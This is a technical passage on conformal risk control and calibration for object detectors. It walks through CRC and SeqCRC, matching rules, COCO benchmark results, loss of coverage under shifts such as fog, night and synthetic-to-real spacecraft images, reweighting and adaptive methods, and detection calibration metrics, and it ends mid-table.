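Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction from a yes-or-no failure to any bounded loss that cannot rise as the output becomes more cautious. The method, conformal risk control (CRC), has one parameter, λ. To limit missed objects, λ can be 1 minus the confidence threshold, so a larger λ means a lower threshold and more boxes. The loss Lᵢ(λ) is the fraction of objects in calibration image i that the detector misses at that setting, and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. CRC picks the smallest λ for which

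(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands for the loss on the new image, which is not yet known and so is set to its largest possible value. The expected loss on the new image is then at most α.

As an example, take nine calibration images, a target of α = 0.2 and three possible thresholds.

| Confidence threshold | Sum of the nine losses | Plain average | (Sum + 1) / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
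| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.139 | 0.225 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.175 |

The plain average would allow a threshold of 0.3, but the corrected average allows only 0.2. With nine images, the correction is so large that no threshold could meet a target below 10%, even if the detector missed nothing. With 2,500 images, the added term is only 0.0004.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the engineers also knew the loss on the new image at each threshold. They could then find an ideal threshold, the highest at which the average loss over all ten images is at most 0.2. This threshold doesn't depend on the order of the images. If the images are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the ten, so its expected loss at the ideal threshold is at most 0.2. The real threshold is never higher than the ideal one, because the engineers assumed the highest possible loss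 on the new image. Lowering the threshold cannot increase the loss, so the bound also holds at the real threshold.

If the loss is 1 when a box fails to contain its object and 0 otherwise, CRC gives the same margin as split conformal prediction. CRC is also not very conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent images and losses that change smoothly enough, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), where α is the target, B is the maximum loss and n is the number of calibration images. With B = 1 and 2,500 images, this bound is within 0.0008 of the target.

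*Conformal Risk Control* tests its method, CRC, on outlining gut polyps in images, with the fraction of polyp pixels missed as the loss and a target of 0.1. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images, the mean loss was 0.0987 and the standard deviation was 0.0114, so the loss on a single division can easily reach 0.11.

Like coverage, the bound holds only on average. An average loss of 2% could mean that the detector misses one object in 50 in every crowded scene, or that it misses every object in one image out of 50.

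### Setting the threshold, the margin and the class set

CRC sets one parameter, but a detector with conformal margins and class sets needs three. Andéol and colleagues developed Sequential Conformal Risk Control (SeqCRC), which first sets the confidence threshold. For the boxes that remain, it then separately sets a margin and a rule for the set of plausible classes.

The second step complicates the proof. The right margin depends on which boxes the threshold keeps, and the engineers chose that threshold using the calibration images but not the new one, so the calibration images and the new image are no longer interchangeable. Using separate calibration images for each step would solve this but leave less data for each.

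SeqCRC instead calculates two thresholds from the same images. For the cautious threshold, it sets the loss on the new image to B, as in ordinary CRC. For the optimistic one, it sets that loss to zero. In the nine-image example, the cautious threshold is 0.2 and the optimistic threshold is 0.5, since (2.00 + 0)/10 is exactly 0.2. The ideal threshold, which would use all ten images, must lie in the range 0.2 to 0.5.

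SeqCRC calculates the margin using the boxes that pass the optimistic threshold of 0.5. Fewer boxes pass this threshold, so the losses are larger and the margin is at least as wide as the ideal threshold would require. On new images, the system uses the cautious threshold of 0.2, which keeps more boxes and can only reduce the loss. The same argument applies to the class sets.

The first step must also leave enough boxes for the second. For each possible threshold, SeqCRC checks what the losses would be with the largest allowed margin and class set, and rejects the threshold if those losses are still too high. The error budgets for location and class must each exceed the budget for the threshold by at least 1/(n + 1).

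The user divides the total allowed error before looking at the calibration data. With 5% for location and 5% for class, the larger of the two losses on an image has an expected value of at most 10%, because the larger of two non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum. This 10% excludes the error allowed for the threshold, which is 2% in the main experiments. Including it would raise the joint bound to 12%.

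### Matching predictions to true objects

To calculate a loss, SeqCRC has to decide which predicted box belongs to which true object. It pairs each true object with the nearest predicted box, and several objects can share one box. Andéol and colleagues tried four definitions of "nearest":

- The Hausdorff distance is the smallest margin, in pixels, that would make the predicted box contain the true one. It ignores the class.
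- The class distance is 1 minus the probability that the detector gives to the true class. It ignores the position.
- The mixed distance gives a weight of 0.25 to the class distance and 0.75 to the Hausdorff distance.
- The generalised IoU distance depends on the overlap of the boxes and on the empty space between them.

Matching can also break the assumption that extra boxes never increase the loss. Suppose the detector has labelled a bus correctly but drawn a box that cuts off its front. Lowering the threshold adds a larger box that contains the whole bus but has the label "truck". Matching by Hausdorff distance now pairs the bus with the larger box, because that box needs no margin to contain it, and the class loss can rise from 0 to 1.

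This matters because CRC's guarantee doesn't cover such losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some losses that rise and fall, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum whatever the target. They therefore replace each image's loss at a given threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any lower one, and SeqCRC does the same. The new curve never rises as the threshold falls, and it is never below the true loss, so the guarantee still holds. However, the replacement makes margins wider and class sets larger. To limit this effect, Andéol and colleagues discard all boxes with a confidence below 0.001, where the losses rise and fall the most.

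One can also average the losses first and then correct only the average curve. This avoids taking the worst case for each image separately, but according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the guarantee then holds only asymptotically, as the amount of calibration data grows to infinity.

### The COCO benchmark

Andéol and colleagues tested hundreds of combinations of losses, matching rules and set types on two detectors, DETR-50 and YOLOv8x. They split the 5,000 validation images of COCO evenly between calibration and testing. They acknowledge that these images are not ideal, since developers may already have used them to select the models.

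The table gives their results for DETR-50 with budgets of 2% for the threshold, 5% for location and 5% for class. The location loss is the fraction of true objects that their widened boxes do not fully contain. In all four rows, the margins are multiplicative and the system keeps an average of 18.9 boxes per image.

| Matching rule | Average stretch | Classes per set | Joint loss (target 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
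| Hausdorff | 1.06 | 44.3 | 0.092 |
| Class | 15.24 | 1.0 | 0.091 |
| Mixed | 1.24 | 12.5 | 0.094 |
| Generalised IoU | 30.05 | 45.7 | 0.090 |

All four rules meet the target, but most of the outputs would be useless. The Hausdorff rule gives tight boxes but puts more than half of COCO's 80 classes in each label set. The class rule gives precise labels, but its boxes would usually fill the image. The mixed rule is a compromise, although a set of 12 classes is still of little use to a driver.

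Across all the DETR-50 runs at this target, the location loss ranged from 0.044 to 0.052 and the class loss from 0.042 to 0.050, against a budget of 0.05 for each. The paper's summary reports a best stretch of 1.056 and a best class set size of 1.044, but these come from different matching rules, and no run at this target achieved both. With a joint target of 20%, the mixed rule reached a stretch of 1.04 with an average of 0.9 classes per set, which means that some sets were empty.

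A weaker guarantee also gives smaller boxes. With Hausdorff matching and additive margins, the stretch was 1.58 when the boxes had to contain whole objects. It fell to 1.09 when the loss was the average share of each object's area left outside the boxes.

The published results for YOLOv8x are less reliable. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) reran four configurations with the official code and got similar numbers of boxes and similar class sets, but much smaller margins. In one configuration, the stretch was 1.24, compared with 4.54 in the original paper.

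They traced the difference to how the code converts boxes from the resized image back to the original. When the detector processes images of different sizes together, the code fails to remove the padding around them, so the boxes land far from the objects. Average precision was 45.1 with one image at a time and 10.7 with eight. In a smaller test of 600 images, processing eight at a time raised the stretch from 1.24 to 4.70, which is close to the published figure.

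The original paper does not state how many images were processed together, so this explanation is likely but not certain. If it is correct, the paper's conclusion that YOLOv8x needs much larger margins than DETR-50 results mostly from a software error. The published location loss for that configuration was 0.049, just within the budget, so the guarantee held even with badly misplaced boxes, and only the size of the margins could have revealed the problem.

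### Boxes in the wrong place

SeqCRC's main losses for the threshold only compare the number of boxes with the number of objects. The stricter one is 1 if the system keeps fewer boxes than there are objects, and 0 otherwise. The milder one is the shortfall as a fraction of the number of objects. If the detector in the opening example draws six boxes around pedestrians and four around lampposts, it has ten boxes for ten people, and both losses are zero.

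Andéol and colleagues reply that a good detector's most confident boxes are usually close to real objects, and that a threshold loss that accounts for position was unnecessary in their experiments. For other detectors and data, they propose losses that require a box to contain each object or lie close to it, but they generally did not test these.

The location step partly corrects the problem because it includes every labelled object. Each of the four missed pedestrians is matched to the nearest box, perhaps one around a lamppost or another person, and counts as a loss unless the widened box contains them. But if a missed pedestrian stands close to a detected one, a wide enough margin around the detected pedestrian will contain both. The loss is then zero, although the system still reports one person where there are two. This may be enough for a car that only has to avoid the area inside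 the box, but not for a system that counts people or predicts where each will walk.

Taylor and colleagues use a stricter loss to set the threshold. An object counts as found only if a box of the right type (vehicle, two-wheeler or person) overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. They match boxes in order of confidence, so a less confident box cannot replace a more confident one as the match for an object. Lowering the threshold therefore never increases the loss, so the loss needs no correction.

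### False alarms

None of the threshold losses above penalises extra boxes, so a detector can minimise any of them by keeping every box it produces. CRC therefore puts no limit on false alarms. In an example from Andéol and colleagues, the detector labels the moon as a kite, but the image still counts as a success because all the real objects are covered.

DETR-50 kept 18.9 boxes per image, far more than the seven or so labelled objects in an average COCO image. With the stricter counting loss, it kept 26.4. Some of the extra boxes may surround real objects that nobody labelled, since COCO's labels are inconsistent. In one image, the annotators marked some books individually and others as a block.

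Extending SeqCRC to precision is difficult because precision can rise or fall as the threshold changes. Andéol and colleagues found that the correction for losses that behave this way generally fails here, because the corrected loss is too large even at its lowest point. Learn Then Test can handle such losses, and other researchers have used it to control precision and recall together in medical images. Hulsman and colleagues chose CRC instead because it needs less calibration data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives the bound from stability. Roughly, a method is stable if the parameter it chooses without a given case does about as well on that case as the parameter it chooses with it.

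Researchers currently usually fix the miss rate and report the resulting false alarms. Hulsman and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of the nodules in an average scan. For nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, their detector found 91.35%, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. Clinical systems typically operate at one to four. On a set of nodules with low agreement among radiologists, Taylor and colleagues reported 118 false alarms per scan, and they found similar numbers for road images at night.

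Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that the user first choose how many false alarms to accept for each missed object avoided. If this ratio is nine to one, the system should keep every box with at least a 10% chance of being real. This rule minimises the expected loss if the probabilities are accurate, but it does not guarantee a miss rate. They plan to add such a guarantee by applying CRC to the ratio.

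### Objects without a candidate box

Lowering the threshold can only recover boxes that the detector has already produced. If the network never proposes a box for a half-hidden pedestrian, or if non-maximum suppression deletes that box as a duplicate of the one around the person in front, the pedestrian will be missed at any threshold.

The SeqCRC theory excludes the worst of these cases by assumption. The detector must produce at least one box in every image that contains an object if objects can share a box, or at least as many boxes as objects if each needs its own. Under the first assumption, a missed pedestrian is always formally recoverable because a box elsewhere in the image can expand until it contains them, but the car can't locate the pedestrian from a box that large.

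Under Taylor and colleagues' loss, a predicted box far from an object does not count as detecting it, however large the box is. In their road images, YOLOv8x missed 11% to 18% of the objects even with the confidence threshold at 0.001. This detector cannot meet a target below that share, and calibration fails visibly because no threshold satisfies the CRC formula.

The same failure occurred in the larger railway study, where Andéol and colleagues kept the threshold fixed at 0.3 and adjusted only the margins. For YOLOv5 and DETR, two of the three ready-made detectors, the 10% target could not be met with any margin, because too many images with signals had no predicted box to enlarge. Further training on 1,414 railway images made the target attainable for both, although DETR's loss on the test images was still 12%.

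## What happens to coverage when conditions change

Every guarantee so far assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. A car whose margins were calibrated on clear days will eventually drive into fog, where the guarantees no longer apply. How much coverage drops depends on how much the detector's errors grow, which nobody can measure without labelled images taken in the fog.

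### Where the rank argument fails

In the earlier example, the engineers had 99 residuals for the left edge of the box and used the 90th smallest, 6 pixels, as the margin. The proof relies on the new residual being equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list. Suppose the calibration images show clear days and the new image shows fog, where the detector makes larger errors. The 99 old residuals are still exchangeable with one another, but the new one tends to fall near the top of the list. The system still adds 6 pixels, so if residuals in fog exceed that margin 35% of the time, coverage falls to 65%.

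A change of conditions can also raise coverage. Margins calibrated on a mix of day and night images would probably cover more than 90% of objects on a daytime drive, and would be wider than necessary.

Coverage changes only if the distribution of the detector's residuals changes. A new camera that tints every image slightly blue changes every pixel, but coverage stays the same if the residuals keep the same distribution.

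### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Take these residuals for the left edge, and assume that clear days and fog have the same distribution within each band:

| Residual | Clear days | Fog |
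|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 pixels | 50% | 30% |
| 2 to 6 pixels | 40% | 35% |
| Over 6 pixels | 10% | 35% |

The event with the largest difference is "over 6 pixels", at 35% against 10%, so the distance is 0.25.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, show that coverage can fall by at most this total variation distance. For a fixed calibration set, the margin is also fixed, so "the new residual is within the margin" is a single event. Its probabilities in fog and on clear days can differ by at most this distance. This is true for every calibration set, so it is also true for the average over calibration sets, which is the coverage. Coverage in the new conditions is therefore at least 1 − α minus the distance. In the example, this lower bound is 90% − 25% = 65%, which is exactly the coverage in fog, so no better bound of this form exists.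 By the same reasoning, the expected loss in conformal risk control (CRC) can rise by at most the distance times the largest possible loss.

The bound is hard to use because the distance is unknown. Estimating it from the images alone requires no labels, but if a program can tell clear images from foggy ones almost without error, the distance between the two sets is close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost no coverage. The harmless blue tint would give the same result. The distance between the residuals is smaller and more relevant, but computing a residual in fog requires the true box. Anyone with enough true boxes from fog could recalibrate instead. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate the distance without knowing the two probability densities.

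The remaining option is to assume a limit on the shift in advance. An engineer who trusts that the distance will never exceed 0.05 can calibrate at 95% to be sure of 90% coverage. If the distance might reach 0.1, the nominal target must be 100%, which requires an infinite margin. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests more refined methods of this kind on ImageNet-C, a standard image classification dataset of artificially corrupted photographs. With Gaussian noise, ordinary conformal sets covered 87% of images at the mildest level and 50% at the strongest, against a target of 90%. The robust methods kept coverage higher, but any fixed limit on the shift eventually proved too small, and a larger limit made the sets larger.

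### Failures hidden in an average

Suppose 95% of images come from familiar conditions with 90% coverage, and 5% come from fog with 30% coverage. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%, even though seven in ten objects in fog extend beyond their boxes. In a test on 100 objects, the three-point shortfall from 90% could easily be chance, since the standard deviation is also about three points. The total variation distance between the mixture and the familiar conditions is at most 0.05, so the total variation bound guarantees at least 85% coverage overall, but it guarantees nothing for the foggy images alone.

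Adding foggy images to the calibration set restores overall coverage, but not necessarily coverage in fog. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) shows this effect in real data. The study set thresholds for two detectors so that they would miss at most 5% of images containing fire or smoke. Both met the target on average over 200 random divisions of the data. They raised the alarm for more than 99% of the images that showed both fire and smoke, but for only 91% to 92% of those that showed smoke alone. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system would be weakest on the images most important for early warning.

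A weak group like this can break the overall guarantee when its share grows, even if no new kind of image appears. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) resampled tissue images from familiar clinics to change only the proportions of tumour and healthy images, and coverage fell below the target.

Driving conditions also persist. A driver who enters a fog bank may stay in it for twenty minutes, and during that time the average coverage across all weather does not predict coverage on the next image.

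### Fog and night with a fixed miss budget

Taylor and colleagues measured both kinds of failure with an unmodified YOLOv8x detector and a budget that let it miss at most 20% of the objects in an average image. Their first dataset, DAWN, contains real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all four, the detector missed 25.1% of the objects in fog and exceeded the budget there in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data. The pooled data used to set this threshold included fog, so the failure came from averaging, as with the smoke images. Separate thresholds for each type of weather brought the miss rate to between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four, but with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

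Taylor and colleagues tested a real change between calibration and use on BDD100K, the set of American driving images. They set the threshold on clear days and applied it at night, where the detector missed 28% to 36% of the objects, depending on the weather. A car could not detect this directly, because the threshold stays the same and a missed object leaves no trace in the output.

Separate thresholds for night restored the guaranteed 20% limit on missed objects but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so a program that plans braking could hardly use the output. There are probably so many false alarms because this detector misses 11% to 18% of objects at any usable threshold. The system can then miss only another two to nine percentage points, so it has to keep almost every low-confidence box to stay within the limit.

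### Synthetic and real images of a spacecraft

The largest reported loss of coverage comes from spacecraft pose estimation, a different task from object detection. The network estimates a satellite's distance and orientation from one image. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained such a network on 28,000 synthetic images from the SPEED+ benchmark and calibrated it on 1,000 other synthetic images. The conformal margin for orientation is an angle, and the true orientation should lie within that angle of the estimate 90% of the time.

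On further synthetic images, coverage was 89% to 90%. Dolgov then tested the network on photographs of a model satellite in a laboratory. Coverage was 21% to 27% under diffuse light, and 9% to 13% under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight, with its glare and hard shadows. Coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of errors, so the distance between the errors on synthetic images and those under the lamp must be at least 0.76.

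These figures are for a network whose last main stage Dolgov had retrained on the synthetic images, without artificial changes of lighting. Another version kept its original image features and trained only a small output network. Its average error under the lamp was larger, at 114 degrees compared with 88, but its coverage there was much higher, at 53% to 59%. Its errors on the synthetic calibration images were so large that its margin was about 130 degrees, compared with about 30 for the first network. The first network's greater accuracy on the calibration images had narrowed its margin much more than it reduced its errors on the real images.

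Dolgov also recomputed some of the network's internal normalisation from unlabelled real images. This reduced the errors, but coverage under the lamp rose to only 11% to 15%, because the margin was still calculated from synthetic images. Restoring 90% coverage would take a margin of about 160 degrees, which includes 78% of all possible orientations.

The network was deliberately simple and too inaccurate to use for navigation, so a good detector might lose much less coverage. The network's margins were accurate on every test with synthetic images, and nothing in those tests indicated what would happen on real ones.

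### Adverse weather on KITTI and unusual scenes on CODA

*Conformal Prediction Meets Test-Time Uncertainty in Vision Foundation Models* (Liu and Mohanty, 2025) tested two "open-vocabulary" models, which look for whatever objects a user names in text, on KITTI images in normal and adverse weather. With a 90% target, Grounding DINO, the detector of the two, reached 67.2% coverage in normal weather and 65.3% in adverse weather. The drop of about two points is weak evidence that conformal methods survive a change of conditions, because coverage was already far below target in normal weather.

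The results for other targets suggest that the rest of the shortfall may come from objects the detector missed. In normal weather, coverage was 60.1% for an 80% target and 70.4% for a 95% target, so it was about three quarters of the target in all three cases. In adverse weather, it was almost exactly 73% of the target each time. This pattern would arise if the threshold was based only on objects the detector found, while coverage was measured over all objects, including the quarter or so it missed. Liu and Mohanty instead attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of locating and classifying an object at the same time.

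The other model, CLIPSeg, assigns a class to each pixel. With a 90% target, its coverage was just under 90% in both normal and adverse weather. However, the published threshold is 0.248 for normal weather and 0.251 for adverse weather, so the study appears to have recalculated it for each condition. If so, the result doesn't show that a threshold from normal weather still works in bad weather. The average again hid low coverage in one group, since only 58% of pixels on moving objects were covered in normal weather.

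In the other experiment, Ries and colleagues tested their BDD-trained detector on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, using the eight classes that the datasets share. They describe this as an evaluation under distribution shift. Boxes widened by fixed margins contained 72% of objects, and boxes widened by scaled margins contained 70%. Both figures are above the guaranteed 60% and only two points below the results on BDD.

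Ries and colleagues state that all their experiments randomly split the data into 80% for calibration and 20% for evaluation, and they list the same split for CODA's 4,931 predictions. The margins for CODA therefore appear to come from about 3,900 labelled predictions on CODA itself. The shift was between training and calibration, which the proof allows, and the calibration and evaluation data remained exchangeable. So the experiment shows only that a detector can be recalibrated for new scenes. To test an unannounced change, they would have had to apply margins calibrated on BDD to CODA's predictions.

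### Do margins widen on unfamiliar images?

A system could use wide margins as a warning if the margins widen when conditions change. Fixed margins are the same in every image, so a system cannot use them this way. It cannot use Dolgov's angles either, because they were as narrow for a wrong orientation as for a correct one.

Prediction sets for class labels can grow, but may grow far too little to maintain coverage. In Correia and Louizos's experiments on ImageNet-C, coverage fell from 79% at the mildest level of corruption to 30% at the most severe, averaged over 15 types of corruption. The average set grew only from 2.7 to 3.3 classes. To achieve 90% coverage at the most severe level, a set would have needed about 339 of the 1,000 classes.

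An uncertainty-scaled margin widens when its uncertainty estimate, σ, rises, but σ has to rise in proportion to the errors to preserve coverage. If fog doubles the typical error on an edge and σ rises only from 2 to 2.2 pixels, the margin grows by a tenth and coverage falls. Ries and colleagues' detector learned σ from its errors on training images, so it can recognise small or half-hidden objects as difficult, but nothing in the training makes σ rise on kinds of scene absent from those images. Their CODA results cannot show whether σ rose, because calibration on CODA would correct for a σ that was uniformly too small. In discussing limitations, they describe the benefit of scaling as less pronounced on CODA, but their figures show that it improved the IoU by 5.7 points on CODA and by 3.0 on BDD.

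Disagreement between several networks is another possible source of σ. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained groups of four networks to find cars in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They gave each detection an uncertainty value that was higher when the four networks were less confident that a car was there. They chose a cut-off for clear weather so that at most 10% of the accepted detections in an average frame would be wrong. With the same cut-off, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain.

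The uncertainty values barely changed in the rain. Their median moved by at most 0.03 among both correct and wrong detections. The AUROC, which measures how well the values separate wrong detections from correct ones, rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856. However, the share of wrong detections rose from 33% to 42%, and they were spread differently over the frames. The rainy scenes also differed in place and traffic, so rain may not be the cause.

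The reported uncertainty sometimes increases when conditions change. Correia and Louizos tested an existing method that enlarges prediction sets when the model spreads its probability over many classes. At the most severe level of corruption, it raised coverage from 30% to 86%, but coverage was only 31% when the mix of classes also changed.

### Weighting the calibration data

Several methods for restoring coverage keep the old calibration data but give more weight to images that resemble the new conditions. The best-known method, proposed by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019, weights each calibration image by its likelihood ratio, which is the image's probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones.

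Suppose 80% of the calibration objects come from clear images and 20% from foggy ones, and a margin of 8 pixels covers 95% of the clear objects and 70% of the foggy ones, or 90% overall. The car then moves to a coast where the proportions are reversed, and coverage drops to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for clear images and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for foggy ones. The weighted method looks for a margin that covers 90% of the reweighted data. If 15 pixels cover all the clear objects and 87.5% of the foggy ones, that is the new margin. (The exact method also includes the new image's own weight, with an infinite residual, to play the part of the "+1" in the ordinary formula.)

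Weighting the calibration images restores the guarantee only if the relation between an input and its true answer stays the same and only the inputs change, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. The calibration set must also contain images like the new ones, because weighting cannot add fog to a set that has none. Dolgov rejects the method for spacecraft because the synthetic and real images barely overlap. With correct weights, the margin would then become infinite, which would at least be an accurate warning.

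The third condition is knowing the weights. In practice, engineers have to estimate them from unlabelled images of the new conditions, which is difficult because images are complex data. In Correia and Louizos's experiments, estimated weights recovered only part of the lost coverage.

Correia and Louizos's method also uses unlabelled images, but without estimating how probable each image is. They can't identify the true class's score without labels, but they know it lies between the lowest and highest scores of all the possible classes. From these two extremes they calculate an upper limit on the average coverage gap across all possible targets, then choose the weights that minimise this limit. The limit is based on optimal transport, which measures how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match another. A second version replaces the two extremes with the score of a random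 class and the score of a class drawn from the model's probabilities.

The table gives their results on ImageNet-C for a 90% target, with 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled corrupted ones. Each cell shows the coverage and the average number of classes in a set.

| Weights | Mildest level | Middle level | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79%, 2.7 | 59%, 3.3 | 30%, 3.3 |
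| Estimated likelihood ratio | 84%, 5.3 | 72%, 13 | 48%, 29 |
| Optimal transport, lowest and highest scores | 93%, 18 | 89%, 72 | 75%, 151 |
| Optimal transport, random and model-drawn classes | 95%, 29 | 94%, 123 | 84%, 266 |
| Best achievable | 90%, 11 | 90%, 80 | 90%, 339 |

Transport weights recover most of the coverage, but not all of it at the most severe level of shift, where the sets are so large that they are effectively uninformative. At the mildest level the sets are larger than necessary, and Correia and Louizos warn that the weights can make coverage worse if there is little or no shift, so they advise checking for a shift first. Applying the method to the edges of a box takes extra work because an edge has many possible positions. They suggest dividing the range of positions into bins and treating each bin as a class.

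*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) replaces the missing labels with the model's own guesses, partly randomised where the model is unsure. This reduces the loss of coverage on small image-classification datasets, but again makes the prediction sets larger. The guesses are least reliable where the shift is largest.

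For missed objects, Farinhas and colleagues developed non-exchangeable CRC (2024), which lets the user give less weight to calibration cases that seem unlike the new one. According to Taylor and colleagues, it lowered the average miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a limit of 20%, on artificial time series with sudden changes. Its guarantee still includes an unknown total variation term, so users have to guess the weights. They often favour recent cases, which suits gradual change such as dusk. This would help little at the edge of a fog bank, where the most recent images are all clear. It also requires labels for those images.

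### Calibrating for each condition

Calibrating separately for each condition avoids the problem of weights because it uses only data from that condition. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested a tissue classifier on images from clinics that were not in its training data, coverage fell below the target, and recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from those clinics restored it. Taylor and colleagues' thresholds for each type of weather worked in the same way.

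To use separate thresholds, the car needs a monitor that recognises the condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues took the weather from the dataset's labels, and the estimators they built to recognise it from the camera image did not isolate fog. Separate thresholds also don't necessarily improve decisions overall. When they minimised a weighted sum of missed objects and false alarms instead of fixing the miss rate, using a different threshold for each weather changed the total by only −2% to +3%.

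If the monitor is uncertain which condition applies, the system can combine conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman et al., 2025) trains a second model to estimate the probability that an image belongs to each known condition. If the estimate is 70% fog and 30% clear day, the margin must cover 90% of a mixture with those proportions. The guarantee holds even if the second model is wrong about individual images, provided that its average probabilities are correct for each environment in which the system might operate and the system uses those averages. But every new image must come from one of the conditions in the calibration data. A model trained only on fog and clear days would still divide its probability between those two when given an image of a sandstorm.

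Each condition also needs enough independent data, which is harder to collect than it seems. Patel and Jung calculated how many recordings are needed to show that no more than 10% of accepted detections are wrong in a given condition. If the true rate is just above 10%, each recording could still have a probability of nearly 0.9 of containing no errors, and n independent recordings a probability of nearly 0.9ⁿ. Bringing this below 2.5% takes at least 36 recordings, and none may contain a wrong acceptance. If the limit on wrong detections is 1% instead of 10%, at least 368 are needed. The validation part of nuScenes, one of their two datasets, has 24 daytime recordings in rain, too few for either limit.

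There are far more frames than recordings, but neighbouring frames are not independent. In Patel and Jung's analysis, 168 of 240 tests gave a clear result when each frame was counted as independent, but only five did when whole recordings were counted instead. Even the rise to 17% in rain is therefore not firmly established.

### Adjusting margins from later labels

If the true answers arrive soon after each prediction, a system can use them to correct its margins. Gibbs and Candès introduced this approach, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. In a simple version with a 90% target, the margin grows by 0.9 pixels after each failure and shrinks by 0.1 pixels after each success. After T objects with M failures, the margin has changed by 0.9M − 0.1(T − M) = M − 0.1T pixels. If the margin always stays within 50 pixels of its starting value, the failure rate M/T differs from 10% by at most 50/T,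 which is five percentage points after 1,000 objects. This result does not depend on exchangeability, so it holds through fog, night and any other change in conditions.

However, the result is an average over time, and the system adapts only after it has failed. If a car enters fog with a margin of 6 pixels and a failure rate of 35%, the margin grows by an average of 0.25 pixels per object at first and then more slowly, so adding 9 pixels takes more than 36 objects. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to shorten this delay.

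A larger obstacle for detectors is that nobody labels the true boxes while the car is driving. Dolgov raises the same objection for a spacecraft in orbit, which has no labels to show that its estimates are wrong. The approach could suit a fixed camera whose operators check a sample of images every day, or a railway line where a later, closer view of a signal shows where it was, but the labels would come too late to help a car driving into fog for the first time.

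## Calibrated confidence in object detection

Conformal margins concern only the position of a box. To estimate how likely the box is to surround a real object of the right class, most systems rely on the confidence score. Confidence calibration is the agreement between a detector's scores and the quality of its detections. It is distinct from the calibration set used in conformal methods, although engineers usually need held-back labelled images for both.

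A detector can have either good calibration or valid coverage without having the other, as two invented detectors illustrate. The first gives every box a score of 0.7, and 70% of its boxes are correct. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but cannot be used to separate correct boxes from incorrect ones, since a threshold of 0.5 keeps every box and a threshold of 0.8 removes them all.

The second detector also gets 70% of its boxes right, but it scores the correct ones between 0.97 and 0.99 and the wrong ones between 0.90 and 0.97. Its conformal margins contain 90% of detected objects, as intended, because they are calculated without the scores. However, a program that treated the scores as probabilities would estimate that about one box in 30 is wrong, when three in ten are. An engineer who knew to set the threshold at 0.97 would still find these scores far more useful than the first detector's.

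### What a score of 0.8 refers to

An image classifier gives each image one label, which is either right or wrong. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 are right. A detector's box can have the right class but cover only half the object, so its score could mean several things. A score of 0.8 could mean that 80% of boxes with that score have the right class and reach a set IoU with a real object. It could also mean that the average IoU of those boxes is 0.8, or it could combine the two measures.

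*Beyond Classification* (2023) expresses this choice as a link function, which sets the value each box's score should match. One version sets this value to 1 for boxes that reach an IoU threshold and 0 for the rest, and another sets it to the box's IoU. The paper also found that detectors with equal average precision (AP) can differ in calibration. RetinaNet and FCOS had the same AP on medium-sized objects, but FCOS had the smaller calibration error.

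The most common measure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), uses the IoU threshold to decide which boxes are correct. It sorts boxes into bins by score, compares the mean score in each bin with the precision, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), an early study, corrected scores using a box's position and size as well as its score, so a small box at the edge of the image can get a different correction from a large one in the middle.

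D-ECE ignores how closely the correct boxes fit their objects. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore introduced the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE), as part of a wider test in which a detector must also accept or reject whole images. For one class, it is

LaECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × | mean scoreⱼ − precisionⱼ × mean IoUⱼ |,

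where nⱼ is the number of boxes in bin j, n is the total number of boxes, and the mean IoU includes only the correct boxes. They use 25 bins of equal width and average the result over classes, so that common classes do not dominate.

Suppose a detector produces 100 "car" boxes that fall into two bins:

| Score range | Boxes | Mean score | Precision | Mean IoU | Precision × IoU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
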